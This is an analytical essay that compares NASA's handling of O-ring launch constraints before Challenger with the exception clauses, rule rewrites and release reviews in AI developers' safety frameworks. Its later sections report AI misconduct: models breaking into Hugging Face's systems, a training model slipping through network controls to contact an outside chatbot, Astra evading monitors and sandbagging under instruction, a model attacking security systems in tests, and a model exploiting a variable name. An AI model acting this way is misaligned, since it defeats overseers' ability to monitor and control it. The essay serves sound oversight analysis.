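Mulloy blamed human error within the system. Rogers thought the whole system had failed if one person with one letter could remove a constraint that had worried people for so long. Rogers had the better argument, because the record had a place for Wear's approval and someone entered the closure without it. When Sutter asked whether people who read these records looked for all the signatures, Mulloy said they did not. Months after the accident, nobody had corrected the entries.

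The mistake probably didn't change the decision to launch. Mulloy said he had regarded the constraint as still in force, and agreed with a commissioner that formally closing it made no difference to what would have happened. Kilminster, who signed Thiokol's final recommendation to launch, did not believe knowing about the constraint would have changed his advice.

### Did the waivers break the rules?

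The Presidential Commission concluded that NASA appeared to have waived launch constraints at the expense of flight safety, and that no system had forced every level of management to consider them. It found that judgement had failed as well as reporting, with managers accepting more and more risk because earlier flights had survived. The Commission also found that NASA already had a rule sending constraints to Level II, which seems to contradict its complaint about the missing system. Probably both findings are true and nobody enforced the rule.

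Mulloy understood a constraint as a duty to review the problem again before each flight. He said the project had to present data on whether the latest damage was within its experience and whether the earlier analysis still held. If both were true, the flight could go ahead. Under this interpretation, a waiver was the normal result of a satisfactory review.

His reading has some support in how Marshall worked, but it doesn't match the 1980 memo. Mulloy described the procedure as making the next flight "with the acknowledged chance" of a recurrence, whereas the memo required a reason to conclude that the problem would not recur. Whether he met that standard depends partly on what counts as "this problem". Marshall titled the record O-ring erosion in the case-to-nozzle joint, and such erosion happened again on four of the six flights. If the problem was a burned secondary ring, it did not recur,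 and the rationale looks better.

Even if a constraint was a duty to address the problem at each review, as Mulloy read it, there is little evidence that he did so for at least two flights. Nobody mentioned the O-ring damage from 61-A at the Level I review for 61-B. For Challenger, the Presidential Commission found nothing about O-rings in several inches of readiness papers from every level. Mulloy testified that he had reported the damage from 61-C at the last scheduled management meeting before the launch, but the Commission found no technical issues in that meeting's papers.

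The sociologist Diane Vaughan judged the managers more favourably in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She had initially suspected that NASA's managers broke safety rules to keep to the launch schedule, and the waivers looked like evidence of that. After working through the archives, she concluded that actions outsiders took for violations had followed NASA's procedures. Her explanation was the normalisation of deviance, in which each review that accepted some damage led people to see that damage as normal. The "deviance" was from what the designers had expected of the joint, so people could depart far from those expectations without feeling that they had broken a rule.

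Much of the record fits her account. Mulloy had the authority to lift the constraint, did so through an established procedure, and described it to investigators without apparent embarrassment. Wear defended the decisions by saying that the damage was "within our data base", meaning the data from earlier tests and flights, to which each damaged ring that returned was added. Rogers called the phrase slick, and Feynman asked why a ring's survival on one flight meant that the damage would not be a little worse on the next.

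Even Boisjoly, who would later oppose the Challenger launch, said that he had been comfortable with continuing to fly under normal conditions, meaning those within that experience. But Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, had come to believe that the company should stop shipping motors until it fixed the seals. Boisjoly recalled that Ebeling told his colleagues so two or three times a week, though Ebeling admitted that he had not told "the right people". Vaughan's theory explains the managers' reviews better than it explains Ebeling's objections.

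The claim that the managers followed the rules is only partly true of this constraint. Mulloy had the authority to lift it, but keeping it from Level II violated NASA's requirements, and leaving the field joint without a constraint is very hard to reconcile with the 1980 memo. This doesn't prove bad faith, because someone can sincerely break a written rule when everyone around him follows a looser version of it, which is fairly close to what Vaughan described.

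### When a constraint stopped a launch

A constraint had held up a launch before. After severe erosion in a nozzle on STS-8 in 1983, some people wanted to fly the next mission, STS-9, with the nozzles already fitted, but Mulloy refused. NASA rolled the shuttle back from the pad and replaced the rear segment of a booster, which delayed the launch by about two months. These constraints were therefore more than a formality, although Wear, when asked, said he had never refused to waive one.

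NASA could replace the suspect part in 1983, but in 1985 it had no better joint to install. Arnold Thompson, who supervised structural design at Thiokol, wrote that August that some long-term solutions would take several years, although he also urged quick measures such as thicker shims. Refusing a waiver could therefore have meant grounding the shuttle for a long time. Mulloy said that nobody had suggested to him that NASA should stop flying. Two cases are thin evidence, but a constraint may be more likely to hold when a remedy is available and the delay has a foreseeable end.

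The waiver paperwork made Marshall produce an argument for flying, but it was much less effective at making anyone test that argument against the standard in the 1980 memo. Each waiver covered only one flight, so the project had six recorded occasions to reconsider before Challenger. Each time, the motor project's office argued for flying, and Mulloy, who was responsible for getting the boosters ready to launch, decided whether the argument was good enough.

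## Exceptions in AI safety frameworks

Mulloy's reasons for lifting the booster constraint were often weak, but his paperwork shows which rule he lifted, for which flight and on what grounds. AI developers also sometimes depart from their safety rules, usually without a form for doing so. A company can waive a rule, which leaves it in place and records that the company is proceeding without meeting it. The company can also reinterpret the rule so that it doesn't apply to the case, or rewrite it.

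### What a waiver records

A complete waiver has six parts. The booster waivers had something to put under most of them:

| Part | What it records | Booster joints |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The rule that the project does not meet | 1983: the fail-safe rule. 1985: the constraint on the nozzle joint |
| Reason | Why going ahead is acceptable | 1983: tests and the comparison with the Titan. 1985: tests and the erosion model |
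| Scope | The hardware and flights it covers | 1983: every flight with that joint. 1985: one flight at a time |
| Expiry | When it lapses or needs renewal | 1983: no date. 1985: after each flight |
| Approver | Who accepted the risk | 1983: Weeks. 1985: Mulloy |
| Follow-up | The work that should make it unnecessary | 1985: a task force on the seals |

A waiver leaves the requirement in force, so anyone who reads it later can see both the rule and the departure from it. The weakest part of NASA's waiver process was expiry, since many of its waivers went years without a review.

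### OpenAI's competitor clause

The nearest equivalent to a waiver is probably a clause in the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI last updated in April 2025. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for that kind of capability. It must first "rigorously" confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to prove that they are.

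This clause relies on the marginal-risk argument, which holds that a release is acceptable because other developers' models already pose a similar risk. The argument has some merit, because if anyone can already get help with a biological weapon from a model without safeguards, strict safeguards on an equally capable model will mostly inconvenience honest users.

But every developer can make the same argument about the others. If ten releases each raise the risk by 10%, each increase looks small, but together they multiply the risk by about 2.6. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next one, much as Marshall added each damaged O-ring that came back to the data it used to justify the next flight.

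As a waiver, OpenAI's clause handles reasons and publicity fairly well, but it has no expiry, and OpenAI does not commit to restoring its safeguards if the rival improves or withdraws its model. The promise to keep stronger safeguards than the rival is also weaker than it sounds, because the clause applies only when the rival's safeguards are poor.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors, when it assesses whether the safeguards for any release are sufficient. The clause's three conditions do not apply to that assessment. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, which might include the comparison, but the panel could give some weight to a rival's model without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered a standard.

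### Anthropic's provisions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, treats small and large departures separately. To handle small ones, Anthropic promises either to follow the safeguards as described in its latest Risk Report or to track noteworthy deviations and report them, generally in a later Risk Report, along with their effect on overall risk.

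Anthropic promises to report deviations, but nobody has to approve them first. The reporting can also be slow. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, and each describes the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication. A deviation that began the day after that date might not become public for about seven months. That is still an improvement on Marshall, which never reported its 1985 waivers to Level II.

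Anthropic sets extra requirements for a large departure, in which it judges that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry but justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, the risk its own systems add. The Risk Report must then compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal risk argument plays a "major role", approval by the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy is no longer enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, must also explicitly approve the report.

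It makes sense to require higher-level approval here. But someone has to decide whether the argument played a major role, and the policy doesn't say how. The approval also applies to a Risk Report, which Anthropic doesn't publish with every model, so it is unclear whether the board and Trust would have to give that approval before a release that relied on the argument.

The provisions compare with a NASA waiver as follows:

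| Part | OpenAI: rival without safeguards | Anthropic: deviation from a Risk Report | Anthropic: marginal-risk case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Safeguards for High or Critical capability | Safeguards as last described | No fixed rule |
| Reason | Confirmed release by a rival; no meaningful rise in risk | Effect on risk, usually explained afterwards | Comparison with competitors, and benefits |
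| Scope | One area of capability | Whatever changed | Models in the report |
| Expiry | None | None | Effectively the next report |
| Approver | OpenAI's leadership | Not specified | Board and Trust |
| Follow-up | Evidence that safeguards still exceed the rival's | An account in a later report | Plans to monitor and reduce the risk |

Anthropic has also made commitments that depend on its competitors. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such a case and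 its own safeguards are worse than theirs. If a competitor merely adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it but not necessarily a delay.

None of these commitments covers a close race against a careless competitor, the situation most people worry about. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases but doesn't promise to.

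The two companies also treat uncertainty about competitors in opposite ways. OpenAI must confirm that a rival is careless before it can lower its safeguards under its clause, so the safeguards stay in place when it doesn't know. Anthropic has a duty to delay only if it has clear evidence about its rivals, and it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. However, its plan to maintain its current protections against chemical and biological misuse does not depend on competitors.

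### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other developers have put the exception into the general terms of their frameworks. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, which has since been revised, included a broad provision of this kind. The company described its protections as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it did not make the exception conditional on confirming a rival's conduct or announcing the change.

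Meta built the marginal-risk argument into its thresholds. Its February 2025 framework based them on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model that adds little to what is already available can fall below that threshold, and Meta would then not need to waive a rule to release it.

xAI took a different approach in its August 2025 framework and set a number. A model could pass if it was dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK, which tests whether models lie under pressure. A numerical limit is easy to check, and a developer that misses it will find it hard to pretend otherwise. But few models would need an exception from one this loose.

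### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having High cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not applied the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required for such a model, and had therefore broken SB 53, the California law that holds large developers to their published frameworks. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

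Each side can cite part of the framework. One column of a table lists OpenAI's requirements for a High cyber model, and it simply requires misalignment safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment". The next column explains the risk, and one sentence in it begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". OpenAI in effect treated part of that explanation as a condition on the requirement.

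The Midas Project's reading is more natural, because a reader looking for the rule would look in the column of requirements. OpenAI's reading also has some basis, since a model that can't act for long on its own is less able to do the harm described. The weaker part of OpenAI's defence is its finding about autonomy, because it lists long-range autonomy in its Research Categories, which include dangers it cannot yet measure well. Whatever the rule meant, a release that depended on the model lacking that capability needed a careful written justification.

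Mulloy's defence similarly depended on what "this problem" meant in Marshall's 1980 memo. A formal waiver process avoids some of these disputes over wording, because an official who is unsure whether a rule applies can request a waiver anyway and leave a record.

Both AI companies have specified who settles at least some ambiguities in their frameworks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret its policy, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether its framework covers a model when this is unclear. Publishing these rulings as a set would let outsiders check whether each company interprets its rules consistently, but neither commits to doing so.

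### Rewriting the rule

Anthropic's first published account of its own shortfalls shows how easily an exception can lead a developer to change the rule. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and found four cases in which it had not met the full letter of the requirements, according to its public log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). In one, it finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and it responded by extending the interval to six months. In another, some tests were not designed to provide a required safety buffer, meant to give warning before a much larger model became dangerous. Anthropic said that nobody could yet calculate such a buffer with confidence, and it changed the policy accordingly.

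Anthropic judged that all four cases posed minimal risk, and it was probably right about the three days. It also had a decent reason for the longer interval, because the shorter one rushed its testers and left them less time to improve their methods. The company concluded that it should track compliance better and that the policy needed more flexibility, but an organisation that reviews its own breaches will often prefer the second conclusion.

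The change of 14 May 2025 is harder to judge. Anthropic's security standard for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) describes which attackers the company must be able to stop from stealing a model's weights. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, and called this a minor revision. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3.

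Anthropic gave its reason in the policy's changelog. It said the main danger at that level was that large numbers of people would get help with weapons from an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the safeguards for all kinds of requests, than from theft. In its view, employees added little to the risk because few of them could steal the weights. Theft hardly mattered for the other danger at that level, a model that sabotages AI research from within the company.

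This is a reasonable argument, and Anthropic published it with a marked-up copy of the changes, so outsiders could see much more of the change than Aldrich could see of the booster waivers. But Anthropic did not say in its explanation whether its security would have met the old wording. If it would not have, Anthropic needed relief from its own policy to release Opus 4, and NASA would have called that a waiver. A waiver would have kept the stricter rule as a goal for the company, whereas the amendment replaced the rule and so removed any shortfall to record.

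Version 3.0 of February 2026 went much further. Anthropic had described its earlier policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, which meant pausing if the safeguards were not ready in time. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations alone. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the one that stopped will lose its ability to do useful safety research.

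Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". That counts against the rewrite, because the company could have kept its commitment and added an exception for when a careless rival pulled ahead, roughly as OpenAI's clause does. Someone at Anthropic would then have had to establish that this had happened. However, a promise that a company expects to break isn't worth much, and admitting this early is more honest than waiting. The marginal-risk provisions may also preserve some of the record, since Anthropic would have to explain its use of the argument and get the Trust's approval.

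Anthropic issued four more versions by July. Some added checks, such as the Trust's power to request an outside review of a Risk Report. Others adjusted the threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic admitted had "proven difficult to operationalize". Under version 3.4, a model doesn't cross the threshold by speeding up progress if the overall pace of AI progress is steady or slowing, even if Anthropic thinks it would be dramatically slower without AI's help. The threshold also determines which models count as highly capable, so revising it changes when most of the commitments about competitors begin.

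OpenAI also revised its framework in April 2025, and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the new version as setting stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. In AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the critic Zach Stein-Perlman called the new version clearly better than the old one but complained that it generally doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, so it "isn't much of a commitment". This is a more basic problem than a generous exception clause, because a company that decides for itself what is sufficient will rarely need an exception.

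The same revision removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI argued that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that its usage policies could deal with it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this "entirely unpersuasive" and pointed out that the first version had a Critical threshold for content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* brought back a related risk, harmful manipulation, though the company describes its approach there as exploratory. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for any material change to that document within 30 days of the change, while Anthropic promises to publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect.

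AI developers argue that their knowledge changes too quickly for fixed rules. Anthropic found that its most accurate tests changed so often that advance approval by its board was impractical, and that a specific list of controls for future models was "overly rigid". NASA also accepts that a rule can be wrong for a particular case. Flexible rules are compatible with formal exceptions, because a company can amend a rule it now thinks is mistaken and still record which models would have failed the old one.

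### Astra and the rule to halt

OpenAI's rule for models with Critical cyber capability was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It also expected to update the *Preparedness Framework* before any model reached that level. It had not done so when it announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and the framework's detailed security controls were still those for High models.

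OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, which it was still putting in place. OpenAI said that by 18 August some of Astra's training and evaluation met the requirements, while a significant number of other workloads remained paused. The company had also stopped reinforcement learning, training in which models practise tasks and receive scores, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. That pause followed the July incident in which other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's largest planned training run was also on hold.

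These measures were costly and went well beyond anything Marshall did about the O-rings in 1985, but it is unclear whether they satisfied the rule. On a strict reading, once OpenAI found that a model might be Critical, it should have stopped developing it until it had written down a Critical standard. OpenAI could argue that on 7 August it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, but this argument is weak because in its other framework OpenAI describes treating models as over a threshold when it cannot rule that out. A stronger argument is that its new security requirements were the standard, but OpenAI did not make that argument, and it did not mention the halt rule in its announcements of 7 August, 18 August, 1 September or 3 September.

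On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large training run. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. There was substantial evidence for both conclusions. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. It refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that tempted a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task, Sol attempted an attack in 56 per cent of cases and Astra in none.

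OpenAI did not state what scores would have been too low. Astra was safer than Sol on these tests, but Sol was only a High model. Without a minimum score, readers can't tell whether Astra met a standard for Critical models. OpenAI did not rely on its competitor clause or cite a rival's model as a reason to lower its safeguards.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, with restrictions. A limited set of organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access received it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI also monitored all outside use in which the model operated tools.

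On the same day, in *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a weakness in that monitoring. Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information there. When researchers instructed it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests undetected and sometimes get past the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI stressed that the model did this under instruction and was otherwise better behaved than Sol. Like a waiver, the disclosure identified a known weakness in a safeguard and gave the reason for releasing the model anyway. A waiver would also have specified what finding would make OpenAI withdraw the model.

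OpenAI was meanwhile rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dated from 2023. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the company was doing so because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety reasoning before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, and said it was still working on a framework to codify its practices. It published a longer account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*, on 18 November, but does not appear to have replaced the 2025 framework by early December. By then, the first Critical model had been on the market for three months under rules that OpenAI considered out of date.

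A recent incident shows why a record of exceptions would help even with good safeguards. On 20 September, a model in training used a gap in OpenAI's network controls to send questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half more hours to stop the work. In August, it had said its teams should pause an activity if they could not dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. If this alert was in that class, someone either missed the deadline or decided that it did not apply. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause.

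That same month, OpenAI decided against releasing Astra's planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model had done poorly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than its predecessors. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for the decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it. Publishing the bar would address part of his objection, since outsiders could check the decision against it. The *Preparedness Framework* has no pass mark for deception, so nobody could have predicted from it that OpenAI would release Astra in September and hold back the next version.

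## Readiness reviews and deployment boards

A waiver or exception covers one rule. Before a shuttle is launched or a model is released, someone also has to judge the whole product, usually from documents that others prepared. NASA did this through the Flight Readiness Review. AI developers use smaller internal groups, and most developers leave the final decision to senior executives.

### The Flight Readiness Review

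The Associate Administrator for Space Flight began each review by sending out a schedule, and managers at the centres then issued their own instructions for meeting it. The certificates moved up from the contractors:

| Step | What went in | What came out | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level IV: contractors | Their assessment of the hardware they supplied | A statement that it was ready | Signed certificate |
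| Level III: projects and centres | The contractors' certificates | The project manager's endorsement; at Marshall, also a presentation to the centre's director | Signed endorsement, briefing papers |
| Level II: programme office | Each project's assurance that manufacture, assembly, testing and checkout were complete | Certification to the programme manager | Certification papers |
| Level I: headquarters | The certifications, plus problems from earlier flights | A finding that the mission was ready, subject to listed work | Directive and action items |
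| Mission management team, a day before launch | Open work, action items, anomalies and weather | Closed items, or a reason to wait | Meeting papers |
| Polls before launch | Any constraint a participant knew of | Agreement to go ahead or stop | Spoken answers |

The Level I review was a large conference chaired by the Associate Administrator. NASA's chief engineer, the programme manager, the centre directors, the project managers and senior contractors also took part. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident said the review took place about two weeks before launch, although a chart in its hearing record gives about one week. The mission management team took responsibility 48 hours before launch and kept it until the crew had left the shuttle after landing. Senior officials encouraged people to report any new problem that came up between the meetings.

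The review worked mostly by exception, with each level confirming that the work below it was complete and passing up whatever remained open. This was hard to avoid because no meeting in Washington could examine thousands of critical parts. But a project manager who considered a problem acceptable had little reason to include it in the review papers.

### Challenger's reviews

Jesse Moore, the Associate Administrator, sent out the schedule for Challenger on 13 December 1985. Kilminster signed Thiokol's certificate for the boosters on 9 January 1986. On 15 January he and Mulloy signed the endorsement, and the Level I review took place the same day. On 23 January Moore declared in a directive that Challenger was ready to fly, provided the countdown went well and staff finished the remaining work. Marshall's staff recorded the nozzle-joint problem as closed that day.

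The mission management team met at 11 a.m. on 25 January and heard that every action item was complete. The only remaining issue was a cold front, which forecasters expected to bring rain and temperatures in the mid-sixties Fahrenheit.

The Presidential Commission found that NASA had followed the procedure, yet neither Thiokol's certificate nor the endorsement mentioned the O-rings. Mulloy told Rogers that "everyone" had known about the O-ring concern and that it had been in the readiness record up to the meeting on the day before launch. He was right about earlier flights, since headquarters had heard about the damage in the summer of 1985, but the reviewers of this flight were given nothing about it.

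On 27 January the team called off that day's launch at 12:36 p.m. because of crosswinds. It then asked everyone concerned whether a launch within 24 hours was feasible and what constraints they saw, and nobody raised the boosters. By 2 p.m. the forecast was for about 11 hours in the low twenties Fahrenheit. The team discussed what the cold might do to the launch pad's drains, emergency showers and fire-suppression system, and decided to turn on heaters in the orbiter, but nobody mentioned the O-rings. Half an hour later, Ebeling called Thiokol's engineers together in Utah because he had heard the same forecast.

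The reviews up to 25 January could not have weighed the danger of a freezing launch, because nobody was predicting one. If the O-rings had been in the review papers, the reviewers would probably have accepted the erosion, as they had for 51-F. The omission may have mattered more on the afternoon of the 27th, when managers were checking what the cold could harm and had no recent reminder that the boosters depended on rubber seals. The Presidential Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts, but those facts included the objections that Thiokol's engineers made on the evening of the 27th, not just what was missing from the January papers.

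### How the O-rings dropped out of the papers

The omissions began soon after the first damage. According to the Presidential Commission, nobody reported the serious erosion from the second shuttle mission at the 9 March 1982 Level I review for the next flight.

By 1986, senior managers could have learned of the O-ring problem in several ways. Engineers from Thiokol and Marshall were working on the seals in a joint task force, but the task force did not report to Aldrich's office at Level II. Every readiness review also covered anomalies from earlier flights, but the information that reached Levels I and II for Challenger included none of the O-ring problems from flights or tests.

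The main reason was probably that managers at Level III thought the joint had ample margin for erosion as long as technicians did the leak check at 200 psi, so they did not see the damage as critical. An engineer might report that a ring had burned but that tests suggested it would still seal. A manager who accepted the tests would see no need to tell headquarters more than that the booster was ready, so the summary could omit the burned ring without anyone lying.

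The form of the review made this easier. The certificates covered whether the work was complete and whether the design and performance were up to standard. NASA had already waived the fail-safe rule for the joint, so a manager could sign without revisiting that decision. Similarly, the team that met on 25 January could close only items that someone had already raised.

Requiring projects to tell headquarters about any unexpected damage to a Criticality 1 part, even damage they consider acceptable, would be better than having them report every problem. Thiokol's own monthly problem list had already grown too thick for people to read. Marshall would have reported some of this damage if it had followed NASA's requirement to report launch constraints to Level II.

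### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reviews every frontier model it plans to release. It also reviews some systems that only its staff will use, and major changes to existing models, such as publishing their weights. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, conducts the reviews. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed.

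The group works from two reports. The Capabilities Report compiles the results of automated tests. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The group then decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or needs closer study. The Safeguards Report describes the ways severe harm could happen, the protections against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. After reading it, the group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

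The preset scores still leave room for judgement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests of the practical laboratory knowledge that might help a novice make a biological weapon. Astra passed the preset score on two of them and fell short on a third. On the fourth it scored 63 per cent, below the mark of 80, but it had refused many of the questions. OpenAI counted the refusals as correct answers, which raised the score to 90, and treated the model as High. This was sensible, because a model that refuses a question may well know the answer. But reviewers who saw only the raw scores would have counted two passes instead of three.

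OpenAI also asks for any "noteworthy observations" that affect how to interpret the results, so someone has to decide what is noteworthy, as Marshall's managers did. In one test that OpenAI has since retired, the model had to find which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some earlier versions of the model inferred from a variable name containing "single_true" that only one would. OpenAI discovered this by analysing transcripts, and a summary of the scores would not have shown it.

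OpenAI's advisory group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or his designee makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk, and can do so without the group. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* that OpenAI was making the committee an independent oversight body with authority to delay launches.

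A good argument for keeping the group advisory is that it leaves one person clearly responsible for the release. But that person also appoints the group's members. OpenAI also tells the group to keep its requests as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk, which could make members reluctant to recommend a long delay. The board is a stronger check in principle, but OpenAI does not commit to alerting it whenever the chief executive overrules the group.

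OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information, so they could notice if the company released a model against the group's advice. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it doesn't promise to make the group's recommendation public.

For Astra, OpenAI added alignment tests that the model had to pass before staff could use it, followed by a period of restricted use before it became more widely available inside the company. The tests avoid a weakness of NASA's polls, in which silence counted as agreement, because the model could not move forward until it had passed.

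### Anthropic's officer, board and Trust

At Anthropic, a designated member of staff called the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models based on the company's risk assessments. Anthropic does not describe a committee like OpenAI's in its policy. Specialists draft each Risk Report, colleagues look for gaps and weak methods, and trusted outsiders usually comment. The report then needs approval from the officer and the chief executive, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for any plans to develop or release models. Anthropic does not say in the policy what happens if the two disagree.

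The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually receive the report after the executives have approved it. The main exception is the marginal-risk case, in which the board and the Trust must also approve it. Since April 2026, Anthropic has required regular briefings for the Trust and let it approve the choice of outside reviewers. But the policy gives the Trust no general power to stop a release.

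The board and the Trust get the underlying report and the internal feedback on it along with the executives' decision. This could prevent some of what went wrong at NASA, because directors can read the criticisms as well as the conclusion. It is roughly as if Thiokol had attached its engineers' worries to the certificate. At least 200 employees also see the full report, so an important omission would be harder to hide.

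The timing is a weaker point, because NASA held a review for every flight, whereas Anthropic's Risk Reports are periodic and need not accompany a release. Anthropic must publish a risk analysis if it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. For a smaller advance, the officer can approve the release without a new report. This avoids repeating the analysis when two models are nearly the same, but it relies on someone at Anthropic to judge whether they are.

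Internal use can begin even longer before an analysis is published. If Anthropic finds that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those already analysed, it then has 30 days to publish an analysis. The next Risk Report must also explain how Anthropic decided to use such models internally between reports, and whether those decisions still look reasonable. This is a useful check on the company's judgement, but by then its staff may have been using the model for months.

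### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework listed three bodies that might approve its plan for a model approaching a dangerous capability level: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. It did not specify which of them had to approve a given plan, so outsiders could not tell in advance who would be responsible. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a third version of the framework that September, with a refined process for assessing risk.

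OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review models above agreed capability thresholds before release, and it reviewed GPT-4. The board resembled NASA's reviews in that a company that had not built the model took part in the decision. However, Microsoft had a stake in the decision because it wanted to sell products based on OpenAI's models. OpenAI did not mention the board in its announcements about Astra.

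Under Meta's February 2025 framework, research and product teams assessed the remaining risk, with other reviewers as needed. A leadership team could then ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release. The framework did not identify the leaders.

| Organisation | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can block | Document | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, 1986 | Contractors and project managers | Associate Administrator | In principle, anyone whose certificate was needed | Certificates of readiness | After the accident |
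| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive; board; its safety committee can reportedly delay a launch | Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | Findings, sometimes redacted |
| Anthropic | Internal specialists | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Either executive, apparently; board and Trust in marginal-risk cases | Risk Report, not tied to a release | Yes, with redactions |
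| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Not specified | One or more councils | The same councils | Response plan | Not promised |
| OpenAI and Microsoft, joint board | Not disclosed | Joint board | Joint board | Not disclosed | No |
| Meta, February 2025 | Research and product teams | Leadership team | Leadership team | Risk assessment | Not promised |

### Who delayed the releases?

OpenAI has delayed releases over safety several times. In July 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a second delay of a model whose weights the company planned to publish, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*. He wanted more time to review high-risk areas, and the company could not have recalled the weights once they were published.

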